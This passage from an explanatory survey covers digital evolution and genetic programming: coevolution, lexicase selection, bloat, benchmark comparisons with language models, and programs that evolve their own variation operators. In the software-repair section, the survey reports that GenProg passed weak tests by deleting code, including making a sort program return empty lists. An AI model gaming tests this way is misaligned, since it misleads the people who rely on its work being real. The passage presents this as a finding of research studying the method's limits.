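Coevolution can also reduce conflict. In *Tapes Together Strong* (September 2026), Jha, Cicala and colleagues started with 16,384 random 32-byte programs in Z80 machine code. In each round, every program received 24 units of energy and met a partner. The two ran at the same time, each able to read and overwrite the other, and each instruction used one unit of energy. A program with three quarters of the pair's energy had a three-quarters chance of executing the next instruction.

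An added instruction, STEAL, took energy from the partner but passed only 80% of it to the thief. Suppose that copying uses 11 units of energy and a theft takes 10. Two programs that do not steal each gain 13 units in the round. A lone thief gains 21 and its victim 3, but if both steal, each gains only 11. Stealing is therefore always better in the short term, even though two thieves do worse than two programs that do not steal.

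Self-replicating programs evolved and mostly avoided stealing, even when Jha and colleagues paired them at random. Cooperation is usually hard to maintain under random pairing, especially when programs cannot remember earlier partners, as was the case here. Theft drained energy that the thief needed to finish copying, while programs that did not steal built up reserves and ran faster in later encounters. In one case, one of these programs overwrote a thief's code while the thief was still running.

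The waste in stealing was only part of the explanation. In separate runs, Jha and colleagues made STEAL easier to evolve and varied its efficiency from 25% to 95%. The average share of thieves stayed between 17% and 21%, with no clear trend. They also built a simplified model in which the outcome depended on when energy was measured to determine who reproduced. Thieves took over if it was measured after an encounter, and cooperators took over if it was measured before. When this timing could evolve too, cooperators took over unless mutual theft increased the total energy, and even then they kept a substantial share of the population.

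"Cooperation" here means only that programs do not steal energy. They still reproduce by overwriting each other's code.

Jha and colleagues then rewarded programs with energy for two kinds of addition. A program could add a fixed number to its input, which benefited only itself, or add its partner's input, which benefited both. If both partners did the joint task, each earned six units, compared with five each if both worked alone. A program that worked alone after its partner had done the joint task earned seven and left the partner with two. The populations came to favour the joint task, and did it more often when programs interacted only with their neighbours. They solved fewer tasks when free energy was plentiful. When energy was unevenly distributed, randomly paired populations, unlike those limited to neighbours, collapsed into simple programs with little energy. The experiment shows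 that cooperation can support a more demanding calculation, but the researchers chose the calculation and its reward.

### How coevolution stalls

Each side can keep beating the other without either getting better overall. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, a population can cycle through the same three strategies forever, as in rock-paper-scissors. *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution* (2019) calls such cycling the most common outcome of competitive coevolution and cites side-blotched lizards as a natural example. It also reports that earlier experiments had shown no evidence of long-term overall progress.

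A common remedy for cycling is to test new programs against an archive, or hall of fame, of past winners. In Avida, parasites that could still infect earlier hosts played a similar role. *Substitution of the Fittest* (2021) notes that a simple archive can become unwieldy as it grows. *Governing Strategic Dynamics* (2025) points out that cycling can also be useful, because it can keep several strategies alive and stop a population from settling too early on one.

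Coevolution also stops when one side becomes so much better that the other no longer affects it. In the 2014 Avida experiment, parasites died out in 12 of the 50 coevolving populations, nearly always after the hosts had evolved XOR or EQU. Once the parasites were gone, those hosts were under no pressure to find anything new. The losing side can stall as well. If every network failed every test, they would all have the same score and selection could not favor any of them. Researchers have tried to prevent this by giving the highest scores to parasites that beat some hosts but not all.

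A contest may also continue but improve only one trait. Cheetahs and gazelles may have driven each other to run faster, but faster running does not lead to better digestion. Programs can specialise just as narrowly. *Adversarial Genetic Programming for Cyber Security* (2020) describes attackers or defenders that learn to beat only some opponents, and others that can no longer beat opponents they once defeated.

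### Whether coevolution removes the ceiling

Zaman and his colleagues also started 50 coevolving populations with hosts and parasites that could already perform EQU. Complexity quickly fell from its maximum, because hosts could escape by switching to simpler functions that the parasites did not perform. So parasites did not always push hosts towards harder functions. As the parasites caught up, complexity levelled off at about the same height as in the populations that had started with NOT, well above the level without parasites.

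A longer list of functions might raise this limit, since hosts in this experiment had only nine functions they could use to evade parasites. Hillis's sorting networks had an even firmer limit. Once a network sorts every possible list, no parasite can defeat it, and competition with parasites puts no pressure on it to become shorter.

Coevolution can therefore lead a population to evolve functions that nobody specially rewarded, which is an advance on Avida's usual scheme. The results are still limited, because hosts and parasites can compete only in ways that their world allows. Stringmol allows more of these ways than Avida's nine functions do, and it is the best candidate here for a contest that keeps producing new behaviour.

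## Genetic programming and where it levels off

Cicala and colleagues wanted their programs to compute polynomials, but the programs also had to copy themselves, which was a handicap. Genetic programming removes this handicap by having an outer loop do the copying, so the whole genome can serve the task. In 1985, Nichael Cramer bred small programs that multiplied two numbers. *A Comparison of Large Language Models and Genetic Programming for Program Synthesis* (Sobania, Petke and colleagues, 2024) calls his paper the first on the method. John Koza's 1992 book *Genetic Programming* applied the method to dozens of problems and made it popular.

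### The algorithm

Koza's programs are trees. In the tree for *x·x* + 1, the plus sign is at the top, and the product *x·x* and the constant 1 hang below it. A run goes like this:

1. The experimenter chooses the ingredients, such as the operations +, − and ×, the input *x* and some constants.
2. The computer builds a population of random trees from them.
3. It runs every program on a set of test cases and scores the results.
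4. It selects parents. In tournament selection, it picks a few programs at random and takes the best of them.
5. It makes offspring by crossover, which swaps a random branch of one parent for a random branch of the other, or by mutation, which replaces a branch with a new random one.
6. The offspring become the new population, and the process repeats from step 3 until a program passes every test or time runs out.

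In *Automating Parent Selection Configuration in Genetic Programming with Agentic AI*, Hernandez, Chang and colleagues (2026) used a typical recent setup for fitting formulas to data. They bred 500 programs for 50 generations and produced about 80% of the offspring by crossover.

Suppose the task is to find a formula for *x*² + *x* + 1, given only its values at five points. The score is the total error, so lower is better. Crossover swaps the 1 in parent A with the branch (*x* + 1) in parent B.

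| Program | Output at *x* = −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 | Total error |
|---|---|---|
| Target values | 3, 1, 1, 3, 7 | – |
| Parent A: *x·x* + 1 | 5, 2, 1, 2, 5 | 6 |
| Parent B: 2·(*x* + 1) | −2, 0, 2, 4, 6 | 9 |
| Offspring 1: *x·x* + (*x* + 1) | 3, 1, 1, 3, 7 | 0 |
| Offspring 2: 2·1 | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 9 |

This swap was lucky. Each parent has five places to cut, so there are 25 possible swaps, and only three produce a correct program. (The other two correct swaps replace one of the *x*'s in parent A with *x* + 1, giving (*x* + 1)·*x* + 1.) Many of the rest increase the error. For example, replacing *x·x* in parent A with the 2 from parent B raises it from 6 to 8.

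### Selecting specialists

Adding up the errors hides which tests a program passes. Suppose three programs have these errors on four tests:

| Program | Errors on tests 1 to 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0, 0, 9, 9 | 18 |
| Q | 9, 9, 0, 0 | 18 |
| R | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 12 |

Tournament selection favours R, which is slightly wrong on every test. Lexicase selection instead shuffles the tests each time it chooses a parent, then goes through them one at a time, keeping only the programs that did best on the current test. P is selected if test 1 or 2 comes first and Q if test 3 or 4 does, so R never becomes a parent. P and Q each solve half the problem, and crossover may be able to combine their partial solutions.

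Lexicase selection has done better than tournament selection on standard programming benchmarks and keeps more variety in the population, according to *Lexicase Selection Parameter Analysis* (2024). Down-sampling improves it further by using only a random subset of the tests in each generation. With a quarter of the tests, a run can last four times as many generations for the same amount of testing.

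### Human-competitive designs

Koza's group designed electrical circuits by evolving trees of instructions for assembling them and scoring each circuit in a simulator. Several of these circuits did the same job as patented inventions. One filter had the ladder layout that George Campbell of AT&T had patented in 1917. NASA engineers evolved bent-wire antennas, and three small satellites carried one of their designs into orbit in 2006.

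In a 2010 review, Koza counted at least 76 results from genetic programming that were competitive with human work. These are inventions in the sense that nobody had drawn the designs beforehand. But people supplied the components and a simulator that could measure small improvements, and many of the results used the same building blocks as engineers in the field.

### Repairing and improving software

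Genetic improvement starts from existing, human-written software. The repair system GenProg deletes, inserts and swaps statements in a program, taking any new statements from elsewhere in the same program. It once "fixed" a sorting program by making it return empty lists. In 2012 Claire Le Goues and colleagues reported that GenProg had repaired 55 of 105 bugs in programs totalling 5.1 million lines, for about $8 of computing per repair.

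Three years later, Zichao Qi and colleagues checked the repairs. Errors in the testing setup had made some failing repairs appear to pass. Repairs for only 18 of the bugs passed all the tests, and only two bugs had a correct repair. Most of the repairs amounted to deleting the code that caused the trouble, and the tests were too weak to distinguish these deletions from correct repairs.

Speed is easier to measure. William Langdon and Mark Harman evolved changes to Bowtie2, a 50,000-line program that matches DNA sequences, and reported in 2015 that one version ran 70 times faster on average in their tests, with slightly better results. Because they started from existing code, this does not show that evolution could have written Bowtie2. Schulte and colleagues found that a third of random edits to ordinary software leave it working, which helps this kind of improvement by giving selection many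 working variants to compare.

### Writing programs from scratch

Researchers test that ability on two collections of problems, PSB1 and PSB2. The 29 problems in PSB1 come from introductory textbooks and programming competitions and are about right for a beginner, according to *Probabilistic Lexicase Selection* (2023). The 25 in PSB2 are harder. Genetic programming usually gets up to 200 examples of inputs and correct outputs, while language models usually get a description in words.

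The most successful system over the years has been PushGP, which evolves programs in a language designed for evolution. A newer system, Origami, supplies templates for common kinds of loop and evolves only the missing pieces (Fernandes, 2025, *Functional Program Synthesis with Higher-Order Functions and Recursion Schemes*). The table shows how many problems each method solved at least once. The GPT-4o result is from *GP and LLMs for Program Synthesis* (Hernandez, Saini and colleagues, 2025).

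| Method | PSB1 (29 problems) | PSB2 (25 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| PushGP, lexicase selection | 22 | 13 |
| PushGP, lexicase with down-sampling | 25 | 17 |
| Origami | 22 | 11 |
| GitHub Copilot, June 2023 | 26 | 20 |
| GPT-4o, with description and examples | – | 18 |

These totals make PushGP look better than it was, because it solved many of the problems in only a few of its 100 runs. Origami solved fewer problems but was more reliable, succeeding in every run on ten PSB1 problems, compared with one for PushGP. Fernandes listed seven PSB2 problems as unsolved by any genetic programming system, although Hernandez and colleagues had solved one of them once in 100 runs. One of the other six is Spin Words, which requires a program that reverses every word of five or more letters. GPT-4o solved it every time from the description.

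Copilot may have seen some of the problems during training, and a description contains more information than a list of examples. When Hernandez and colleagues gave GPT-4o only the examples, it solved 15 PSB2 problems, two fewer than PushGP. Each system solved some problems that the other could not.

But GPT-4o dates from 2024, and language models have since moved on to much harder problems, while genetic programming still fails at some beginners' exercises. In October 2026, Vals AI's *IOI* (2026) reported that Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra had scored 100% on problems from three years of the International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for the world's best school-age programmers. The models had no internet access and got no score until they had finished. Memorisation cannot explain the result, since the 2026 problems came out after the models' training.

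### Bloat

Evolved programs tend to grow much faster than they improve, which researchers call bloat. For Fizz Buzz, a common counting exercise, Sobania and colleagues found that a typical evolved solution had about 30 lines and a typical Copilot solution about nine. Programs in Tierra shrank instead, because they had to spend time copying themselves. In genetic programming, the outer loop does the copying, and it copies a long program as easily as a short one.

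A crossover swap moves code between two programs without changing the total amount, so on its own it cannot make the average program longer. Selection must be favouring larger programs somehow, and researchers have proposed several reasons:

- **Protection.** Code that does nothing gives crossover somewhere harmless to cut. If 80 of a program's 100 instructions are inactive, four cuts out of five miss the working part.
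- **Removal bias.** A harmless deletion can be no larger than the inactive branch it falls in, but a harmless insertion there can be any size.
- **Numbers.** There are far more long programs than short ones with any given behaviour, so a search that is indifferent to length will usually find long ones.
- **Failure of the small.** Crossover produces some very small programs, which usually score badly and leave no descendants.

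More than one of these explanations may apply in the same run. In *Long-Term Evolution of Genetic Programming Populations* (2017), Langdon found evidence that parent size plays a role. When offspring were worse than the parent that supplied the top of their tree, that parent was smaller than average in 90% of cases. Larger parents therefore had more surviving offspring.

Langdon ran some of his populations for 100,000 generations, and individual programs grew to more than 100 million nodes. He also saw signs of a limit to this growth. Once programs are so large that crossover almost never changes their output, they all score the same. Selection then no longer affects their size, which drifts up and down at random.

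Most experimenters cap the size of programs or penalise long ones. This saves computing time but doesn't make the next improvement easier to find.

### Why changes deep in a program have no effect

A change in a program tree can affect the score only if it alters the result at every level between it and the top. If a mutation changes a branch's value from 7 to 9, but the next operation up takes the larger of that value and 12, the result is 12 either way and the mutation has no effect. Even addition can lose information through rounding. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 0.0000001 to a million gives exactly a million.

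In *Failed Disruption Propagation in Integer Genetic Programming*, Langdon (2022) inserted a random value into deep evolved programs 9,743,720 times as they ran, and 99.7% of the time the output did not change. The share of disruptions that changed the output fell exponentially with depth *d*, at a rate between e^(−*d*/3) and e^(−*d*/5). At those rates, between one in 22,000 and one in 400 disruptions made thirty levels down would change the output.

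Most mutations in such a program are therefore neutral. In the digital organisms of Wilke and Adami, this kind of robustness helped a lineage survive high mutation rates. In a very deep tree, however, variation affects fitness so little that selection has almost nothing to act on. Changes near the top still matter, but a randomly chosen point in an enormous tree is rarely near the top.

To see how this affects long-term progress, Langdon and Wolfgang Banzhaf ran genetic programming for up to a million generations, in imitation of Richard Lenski's long-running experiment with bacteria. The programs had to match a short polynomial, *x*⁶ − 2*x*⁴ + *x*², at 48 points. The largest programs in Langdon and Banzhaf (2019) had almost 400 million instructions. Those in *Long-Term Evolution Experiment with Genetic Programming* (Langdon and Banzhaf, 2022) had more than two billion and were up to 20,000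 levels deep.

The populations never entirely stopped finding improvements, but the depth of the programs limited how many they found. Programs written as a sequence of instructions instead of a tree behaved similarly. Langdon (2026), in *Long Term Evolution Experiments with Linear Genetic Programming*, evolved such programs for 100,000 generations to predict a chaotic series of numbers. The populations typically still found hundreds of improvements late in a run, although long, fit programs had become robust to both crossover and mutation. Progress therefore levels off rather than stops, at least on tasks where a program can always get slightly closer to the right answer.

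### Misleading scores and reusable parts

Some scores are deceptive, meaning that following them leads away from a solution. If nine out of ten test lists are already in order, a sorting program that does nothing passes 90% of the tests. Most half-finished attempts at sorting would scramble some of those lists and score worse, so selection would remove them. Better tests can help, as Hillis's evolving tests did. Novelty search instead ignores the score and rewards new behaviour.

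Other fitness scores give the search no direction. In the even-parity problem, a program must determine whether its input contains an even number of 1s. Flipping any bit changes the right answer, so a program that ignores one or more bits is right on exactly half of all possible inputs, however well it handles the other bits.

Parity is easy for a programmer, who would write a small function for two bits and use it repeatedly. Koza tried to let evolution do the same with automatically defined functions. Each program has a main branch and one or more branches that define functions, which the main branch can call any number of times. All the branches evolve together. The table, from Koza's 1994 book *Genetic Programming II*, gives the number of programs he estimated he would have to test for a 99% chance of success.

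| Input bits | Without defined functions | With defined functions |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 96,000 | 64,000 |
| 4 | 384,000 | 176,000 |
| 5 | 6,528,000 | 464,000 |
| 6 | 70,176,000 | 1,344,000 |

The advantage grows from a factor of 1.5 to a factor of 52. But parity is an ideal case, because the same small function solves most of the problem. Koza also usually set the number of functions in a program and the number of inputs to each in advance, though he later added operations that could change these numbers during a run. Langdon's 100,000-generation populations, which had no such help, did not appear to evolve reusable building blocks.

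One difficulty is that genetic programming selects whole programs by their scores on the current task, so a function gets no credit for being useful on many other tasks. *DreamCoder*, a 2020 system that does not use genetic programming, keeps a library of functions across tasks. Starting from a language whose only recursive function was a basic operator for recursion, it solved 20 introductory programming problems and built up standard tools for handling lists in about five days on 64 processors.

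Origami's results also suggest that program structure is the hard part. Fernandes reports that it solved all 15 problems whose standard solution needed no loop template, but only three of the eight that needed the most complicated template, which has six pieces to fill in.

### Computing time or the method

A run may fail because it was too short or because it could never have succeeded. *Combining LLMs and Genetic Search for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) offers a rough way to tell which, based on experiments in which a language model wrote starting programs for a set of visual puzzles and evolution then modified them. If the score stays low, the programming language probably cannot express the solution. A score that stays high but short of perfect suggests that the run is stuck at a local peak. Only a score that is still rising at the end suggests that the run needed more time. Evolution solved four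 additional puzzles in these experiments, after 22, 35, 50 and 80 generations, so stopping at 20 would have missed them all.

There is good evidence that limited computing power has held genetic programming back. In his 2010 review, Koza found that human-competitive results became more numerous and more intricate roughly as computers got faster. Down-sampling raised the number of PSB2 problems PushGP solved from 13 to 17, mainly by using the same amount of testing more efficiently. Hernandez and colleagues add that genetic programming typically gets far less computing power than a language model such as Copilot, and they left a comparison with equal resources for future work.

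Still, faster computers alone would probably not close the gap. The number of possible programs grows exponentially with their length. In a language with 30 instructions, each additional instruction multiplies the number by 30, so a blind search with ten times the computing power cannot cover programs even one instruction longer. Evolution does better than blind search only when partial solutions score better than failures, and this condition fails for deceptive scores and parity problems, however fast the computer is.

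How a search chooses its next candidates can matter more than how many it tries. According to *Narcissus* (2026), there are so many possible programs that most systems use a rule of thumb to decide which ones to explore first. A PushGP run with the usual settings tests up to 1.2 million programs. In *Fully Autonomous Programming using Iterative Multi-Agent Debugging with Large Language Models* (2025), an older language model that wrote and debugged its own code solved 19 PSB2 problems in Python. Most of the solutions were among its first 100 programs, though that count excludes the enormous amount of computation used to train the model.

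Genetic programming levels off despite a steady supply of new program structures. In the experiment by Gurkan and colleagues, random mutation kept producing new structures, while mutation by a language model kept returning to the same ones. But few of the new structures are useful, and random mutation has no way of learning which ones are. Langdon and Banzhaf's populations ran for a million generations on a machine that performed the equivalent of over a trillion program operations per second, and by the end crossover had become nearly harmless and therefore nearly useless. A longer run would have meant more of the same crossover, which is one reason some researchers have tried to let the method of variation evolve too.

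## Programs that evolve their own methods of variation

In ordinary genetic programming, people write the mutation and crossover code, and it stays the same from the first generation to the last. These procedures, called variation operators, are themselves programs, so evolution could in principle improve them too. Evolving them is the closest evolutionary counterpart of recursive self-improvement, in which a system gets better at improving itself.

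### Why the gains might or might not compound

A better operator produces good programs more often, and if it is also applied to operators, it produces better operators. Suppose an operator finds one improvement per 1,000 offspring, and each improvement makes it 10% more productive. The next improvement takes about 909 offspring and the one after that 826, so progress speeds up. But improvements usually become rarer as a system gets better. If each one also makes the next take 20% more searching, the number of offspring needed rises to 1,091 and then 1,190. Progress speeds up only if operators improve faster than the remaining improvements get harder to find.

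Good operators are also hard to select for. *Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems* (2025) points out that the outcome of self-modifying code is generally unpredictable, so selection can act on operators only afterwards, through the fitness of what they produce. This fitness is a noisy measure, because a good operator can make most offspring worse. Suppose one in 1,000 of its offspring is a breakthrough and most of the rest are slightly worse than their parents. A trial of 50 offspring will miss the breakthrough 95% of the time, and in such a trial an operator that copies its parents unchanged looks better.

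### Schmidhuber's levels

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed applying genetic programming to itself in his diploma thesis, *Evolutionary principles in self-referential learning* (1987). In this design, now called meta-genetic programming, one population of programs evolves to solve a problem, and a second contains the programs that perform crossover on the first. A third population can modify the second, and so on. Schmidhuber (2017) called it the "first concrete design of recursively self-improving AI".

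In the thesis, Schmidhuber also tried a second approach, a small programming language that could refer to and extend itself. He acknowledged that the results showed no concrete cases of self-reference, and he thought the computers available to him were clearly too weak to make such cases likely.

Extra levels make it harder to assign credit. An operator on the third level is good only if it improves operators on the second, which are good only if they improve programs on the first. The levels must also end, either in operators that never change or in a population that operates on itself.

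### Edmonds's coevolved operators

In *Meta-Genetic Programming*, Edmonds (2001) tested a version with one evolving population of operators. Each operator is a tree that receives two parent programs, with a random point marked in each. Its instructions can move a mark up or down, cut a program at the mark, or graft a branch of one program into the other. An operator with a single grafting instruction can do half of an ordinary crossover, and one that just returns the first parent copies it.

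Edmonds's first trials failed because the operators destroyed the variety in the population too quickly. To investigate, he applied 200 random operators to a population of 10,000 random programs. The average score rose only from 4.01 to 4.06, slightly less than selection alone would have achieved, while the standard deviation of the scores fell from 0.64 to 0.58. Operators equivalent to half a crossover lowered fitness by about 2% on average but preserved variety well. He concluded that an operator's average effect may matter less than whether it occasionally finds something much better. He then removed the instructions that reduced variety most.

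In the main test, 600 programs had to determine whether an odd number of their four inputs were 1. A population of 200 operators varied the programs, and ten fixed operators varied those 200. Edmonds ran this system and ordinary genetic programming 14 times each. The best run with evolving operators found a perfect solution after 36 generations, compared with 93 for the best ordinary run. Even if the operators are counted as extra programs to evaluate, it needed 28,800 evaluations instead of 55,800. But the best of 14 runs is a poor guide to typical performance, and the averages were less favourable. With evolving operators, average fitness rose almost in a straight line and then stopped rising, while with ordinary genetic programming the rise slowed but never stopped completely.

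The system was also unstable in several ways:

- **Copying.** Most operators that changed anything lowered fitness on average, so operators that did nothing quickly took over. Edmonds had to mark them down heavily.
- **Runaway growth.** Operators evolved that grafted several branches at once, and programs sometimes grew so fast that the run slowed right down.
- **Brittleness.** When he limited programs to a depth of about 10, progress ceased as soon as they reached the limit, after about 30 generations. The operators settled into combinations that amounted to copying.

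The depth limit is an ordinary precaution against bloat, which suggests how closely the operators had adapted to the conditions they evolved in. The simplest kind of compounding also requires the same operators to be best for changing both programs and other operators, and Edmonds doubted that they would be.

*Evolving the Structure of Evolution Strategies* (2016) describes systems with varying numbers of levels, in which programs at one level evolve the programs below them and potentially themselves. In *Self-adaptation of Genetic Operators Through Genetic Programming Techniques*, Cruz-Salinas and Gomez Perdomo (2017) evolved tree-shaped operators alongside solutions to numerical benchmark problems and reported better solutions.

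### How a Push program builds its child

In Lee Spector's approach, autoconstructive evolution, each program both attempts the problem and constructs its own offspring. The variation operator is therefore part of the program, so a change to the program can alter how its descendants change.

Programs that evolve their own methods of variation need a language in which they can rewrite code without constantly producing nonsense. Spector designed Push partly for this purpose. It has a separate stack for each type of data, such as whole numbers, decimals and true-or-false values. An instruction takes its inputs from the appropriate stacks and puts its result on the appropriate stack, or does nothing if an input is missing. For example, `(2 3 INTEGER.* 4.1 5.2 FLOAT.+)` leaves 6 on the integer stack and 9.3 on the decimal stack. Moving the multiplication instruction to the end, or moving one of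 the decimals between the two integers, gives the same results. Code is also a type of data with its own stack, so a program can copy, cut and join pieces of code as easily as it adds numbers.

Spector (2010), in *Towards practical autoconstructive evolution*, gives a real example from a system called AutoPush. The parent program began with a group containing four instructions and the number 2. The rest of it was:

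`(code_rand integer_rot) exec_swap code_append integer_mult`

It makes a child as follows:

1. A copy of the program starts out on the code stack.
2. In the first group, only the 2 has an effect. It goes on the integer stack, and the other instructions do nothing because their inputs are missing.
3. `code_rand` takes the 2 as a size limit and places a random instruction on top of the copied program. `integer_rot` does nothing.
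4. `exec_swap` swaps the two instructions still waiting to run, so `integer_mult` comes first. It has no numbers to multiply and does nothing.
5. `code_append` joins the random instruction to the front of the copied program. The result is the child.

Six generations later, a descendant with two main parts produced children by a different method, which added a random instruction to each part. One of those children computed the target formula, *x*³ − 2*x*² − *x*. The variation operator had therefore evolved in the same lineage as the solution. However, both methods only add code, so a lineage that kept using them would eventually reach the size limit.

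### Stopping programs from cloning themselves

If a fairly good program makes exact copies of itself, its descendants can only do the same. They soon fill the population, and evolution stops. Applying ordinary mutations to the clones would restart it, but then programs would not need to evolve their own ways of producing variation. Researchers have instead set increasingly strict rules about which offspring may survive.

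| System | Rule for offspring | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Pushpop (2001) | Must differ from their parents | Simple formulas, such as 5*x*² + *x* − 2 |
| AutoPush (2010) | Must differ from ancestors and siblings, and the amount of change must vary along the lineage | *x*³ − 2*x*² − *x* and *x*⁶ − 2*x*⁴ + *x*³ − 2 |
| AutoDoG (2016) | Must themselves be able to produce varied offspring | Replace Space with Newline, in 5–10% of runs |

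Pushpop started from random programs rather than a handwritten ancestor. The populations that adapted had more species, and their programs produced children that were not near-clones of their parents. Selection for solving problems could therefore favour programs that produced variety. But programs could use their mates' code while solving the problem, which made the solutions hard to understand.

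*Evolution Evolves with Autoconstruction* (Spector, McPhee and colleagues, 2016) describes AutoDoG, the successor that solved a harder problem. AutoDoG selects two parents by lexicase selection and runs one of them to produce a child. The running program can copy, delete, duplicate or randomise genes from either parent. Before the child can join the population, it must produce several temporary children with itself as the mate. These must differ from the child and from one another, and not all by the same amount. If the child fails, a random program takes its place, and if that fails too, the system inserts an empty genome.

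AutoDoG had a success rate of 5–10% on Replace Space with Newline, an exercise in which a program prints a text with every space turned into a line break and counts the remaining characters. The best earlier system, which used operators designed by people, had achieved roughly 50%. In one successful AutoDoG run, though, the methods of variation clearly changed. Most children were close to their parents, with half of the edit distances below 20, but some distances reached nearly 2,500. In a comparable run with standard operators, the distances stayed below about 200 after the start.

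The winner descended from a random program that the system had inserted in generation 91 to replace a child that failed the test. Reproduction methods continued to evolve in that lineage, but no existing program had produced its founder. Spector and colleagues called the evidence anecdotal and did not know which of AutoDoG's features were responsible for the result.

### Catching up with standard operators

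A year later, Spector and Moscovici (2017) made three changes in *Recent Developments in Autoconstructive Evolution*. They gave programs instructions for whole operations, such as mutating or crossing over a genome at a chosen rate. They favoured younger lineages when selecting parents. They also deleted genes at random from every new child, usually at a rate of 0.1, so programs that only copied themselves would shrink over the generations, and a lineage had to keep adding material to survive.

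With all three changes, 15 of 20 runs solved Replace Space with Newline within 300 generations, and all 20 had solved it by generation 628. On another problem, Mirror Image, 80% of runs succeeded. Standard PushGP could by then solve Replace Space with Newline in up to about 95% of runs. With only 20 runs, the true rate for autoconstruction could have been between about 50% and 90%, so the two methods were roughly comparable but not shown to be equal.

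Autoconstruction also produced three solutions to String Differences, a problem that genetic programming without autoconstruction had not solved despite many attempts. The first successful program added genes at a rate of about 0.092, almost exactly balancing the random deletions. This is the best evidence that programs can evolve a useful operator, but the new instructions were ready-made operators, so the programs partly evolved a choice among human designs and their settings. The researchers did not report how many runs the three solutions took, and they called the results preliminary in their abstract.

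Digital organisms that copy themselves have made less use of this possibility. In Avida, a program can contain code for varying its offspring, but Spector and colleagues report that this rarely happens and has never contributed significantly to evolution.

### Why mutation rates evolve too low

The simplest aspect of variation to evolve is its amount. Clune, Misevic and colleagues (2008), in *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation*, first tested 15 fixed mutation rates in Avida, running 50 populations at each rate for about 15,000 generations. Populations adapted best at about 4.6 mutations per 100-instruction genome. They then let the rate evolve, as Kumawat and colleagues later did.

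| Mutation rate per genome | Final fitness, as a power of ten |
|---|---|
| Fixed at about 4.6 | 14.45 |
| Free to evolve, starting at 10 | 4.61 |
| Free to evolve, starting at 0.001 | 1.23 |

The mutation rates evolved to far below the best rate. In populations that started at a rate of 10, the rate fell past the best one, and these populations finished about ten orders of magnitude less fit than those held at the best rate. The result was similar when the researchers varied the ancestor, the number of rewarded functions or how mutation rates changed.

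Competitions between otherwise identical organisms showed why. In all 50 trials, organisms that never mutated drove those with the best long-term mutation rate extinct in under 40 generations. The non-mutating organisms could not improve, but they had an immediate advantage because nearly all mutations that affect fitness are harmful. A high mutation rate helps only when a rare improvement appears, and the lineage that would have produced it may die out first.

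The shape of the fitness landscape determines how long that wait is. In a simplified world with ten-position genomes, populations evolved nearly optimal mutation rates if there was no valley between fitness peaks, or only a narrow one. With wider valleys, the optimal rate rose but the evolved rate fell. This fall reinforces itself, because a lower mutation rate makes a lineage even less likely to cross the valley.

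Clune and colleagues directly tested the effect of waiting by competing organisms with the best mutation rate for this world, 0.24, against others with a rate of 0.06. When all the organisms started on the lower peak, the higher-rate group took over in 149 of 250 trials and the lower-rate group in 24, with no winner in the rest. When one higher-rate organism started across the valley, its group took over in 242 trials and the lower-rate group in none.

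Short-sighted selection can also raise mutation rates. *Mutation Rate Evolution* argues that a lineage with a high mutation rate benefits immediately when it finds an improvement, and the high rate then spreads along with the improvement. Clune and colleagues reply that a related theory, which predicts runaway increases, seems to assume a smooth fitness landscape. Where improvements are easy to reach, mutation can produce benefits soon enough for selection to favor it. Kumawat's experiment is consistent with this, since regularly switching the rewards kept mutation rates far higher than constant rewards did. In Clune's populations, however, mutation rates settled below the optimum even when the rewards changed.

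Zero mutation, exact cloning and Edmonds's copying operators all avoid immediate harm by giving up future discoveries. Experimenters have kept variation going by penalising or banning these strategies, so the experimenters, rather than selection, are preserving the chance of later discoveries.

### Operators in 2025 and 2026

Recent work mostly replaces the variation operator with a language model instead of evolving it. *From Hand-Crafted to LLM-Based Variation Operators in Metaheuristics* (Chacón Sartori, Rodríguez-Corominas and Blum, 2026) classifies these methods partly by whether anything the model produces persists after the call. This matters because an operator can accumulate improvements only if something carries over to later calls.

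In *MeEvo* (2026), the model reflects on earlier results, but people wrote the instructions for crossover and mutation in advance. *Meta-Reflective Evolution Effectively Improves Production AI Systems* (2026) introduces CoCoEvolve, which uses a coding agent that searches the history of earlier attempts and tests its ideas before proposing a change. On one data-analysis task, the agent found a rule about payment fees that a single-step mutation had missed. Its proposals can improve as the history grows because the same operator has better information, but CoCoEvolve does not select among operators. Coding agents that rewrite themselves come closer to Schmidhuber's idea.

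### Whether any system has accelerated

None of these evolutionary systems has shown sustained acceleration. Edmonds's best run was faster than ordinary genetic programming, but his populations then stopped improving, and autoconstruction has roughly matched standard operators on a few beginners' exercises. Faster progress within a run would not prove that the operators had improved, since the run might have reached an easier part of the problem. A better test would take operators from successive stages of a long run, apply each set to the same fresh population, and measure whether the later sets found improvements faster. Kumawat and colleagues did something similar with mutation rates and showed that evolved rates could help with new tasks, but not that one gain led to another. The largest measured improvement in autoconstruction, from 5–10% to 75% on the same exercise, came between 2016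 and 2017, when people redesigned the system.

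## Tests for open-ended evolution and the plateaus they found

It is hard to tell by watching whether an evolving system is still adapting, and researchers had to revise their first judgments of both Tierra and the evoloops. A program that prints random strings keeps producing new output without adapting at all. A useful test therefore has to distinguish continuing adaptation from both stagnation and change without adaptation.

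### Activity statistics

In the early 1990s Mark Bedau and Norman Packard proposed a test based on the idea that useful innovations persist. The researcher first chooses which components to count, such as genes, whole genomes or species. Each component *i* has a counter that rises by one for every time step in which the component exists. The total, *aᵢ*(*t*), is its activity, and it drops to zero if the component goes extinct. Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998), in *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*, combined these counters into three statistics:

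- **Diversity:** *D*(*t*) = the number of components present
- **Mean cumulative activity:** *Ā*(*t*) = Σ *aᵢ*(*t*) / *D*(*t*)
- **New activity:** *A*new(*t*) = Σ *aᵢ*(*t*) / *D*(*t*), counting only components whose activity lies between *a*₀ and *a*₁

The limits *a*₀ and *a*₁ bound a narrow range around the lowest activity that suggests a component persists because it is useful rather than by chance. Suppose there are three components and this range contains only the value 3.

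| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activity of A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Activity of B | – | 1 | 2 | extinct | extinct |
| Activity of C | – | – | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Diversity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Mean activity | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| New activity | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 |

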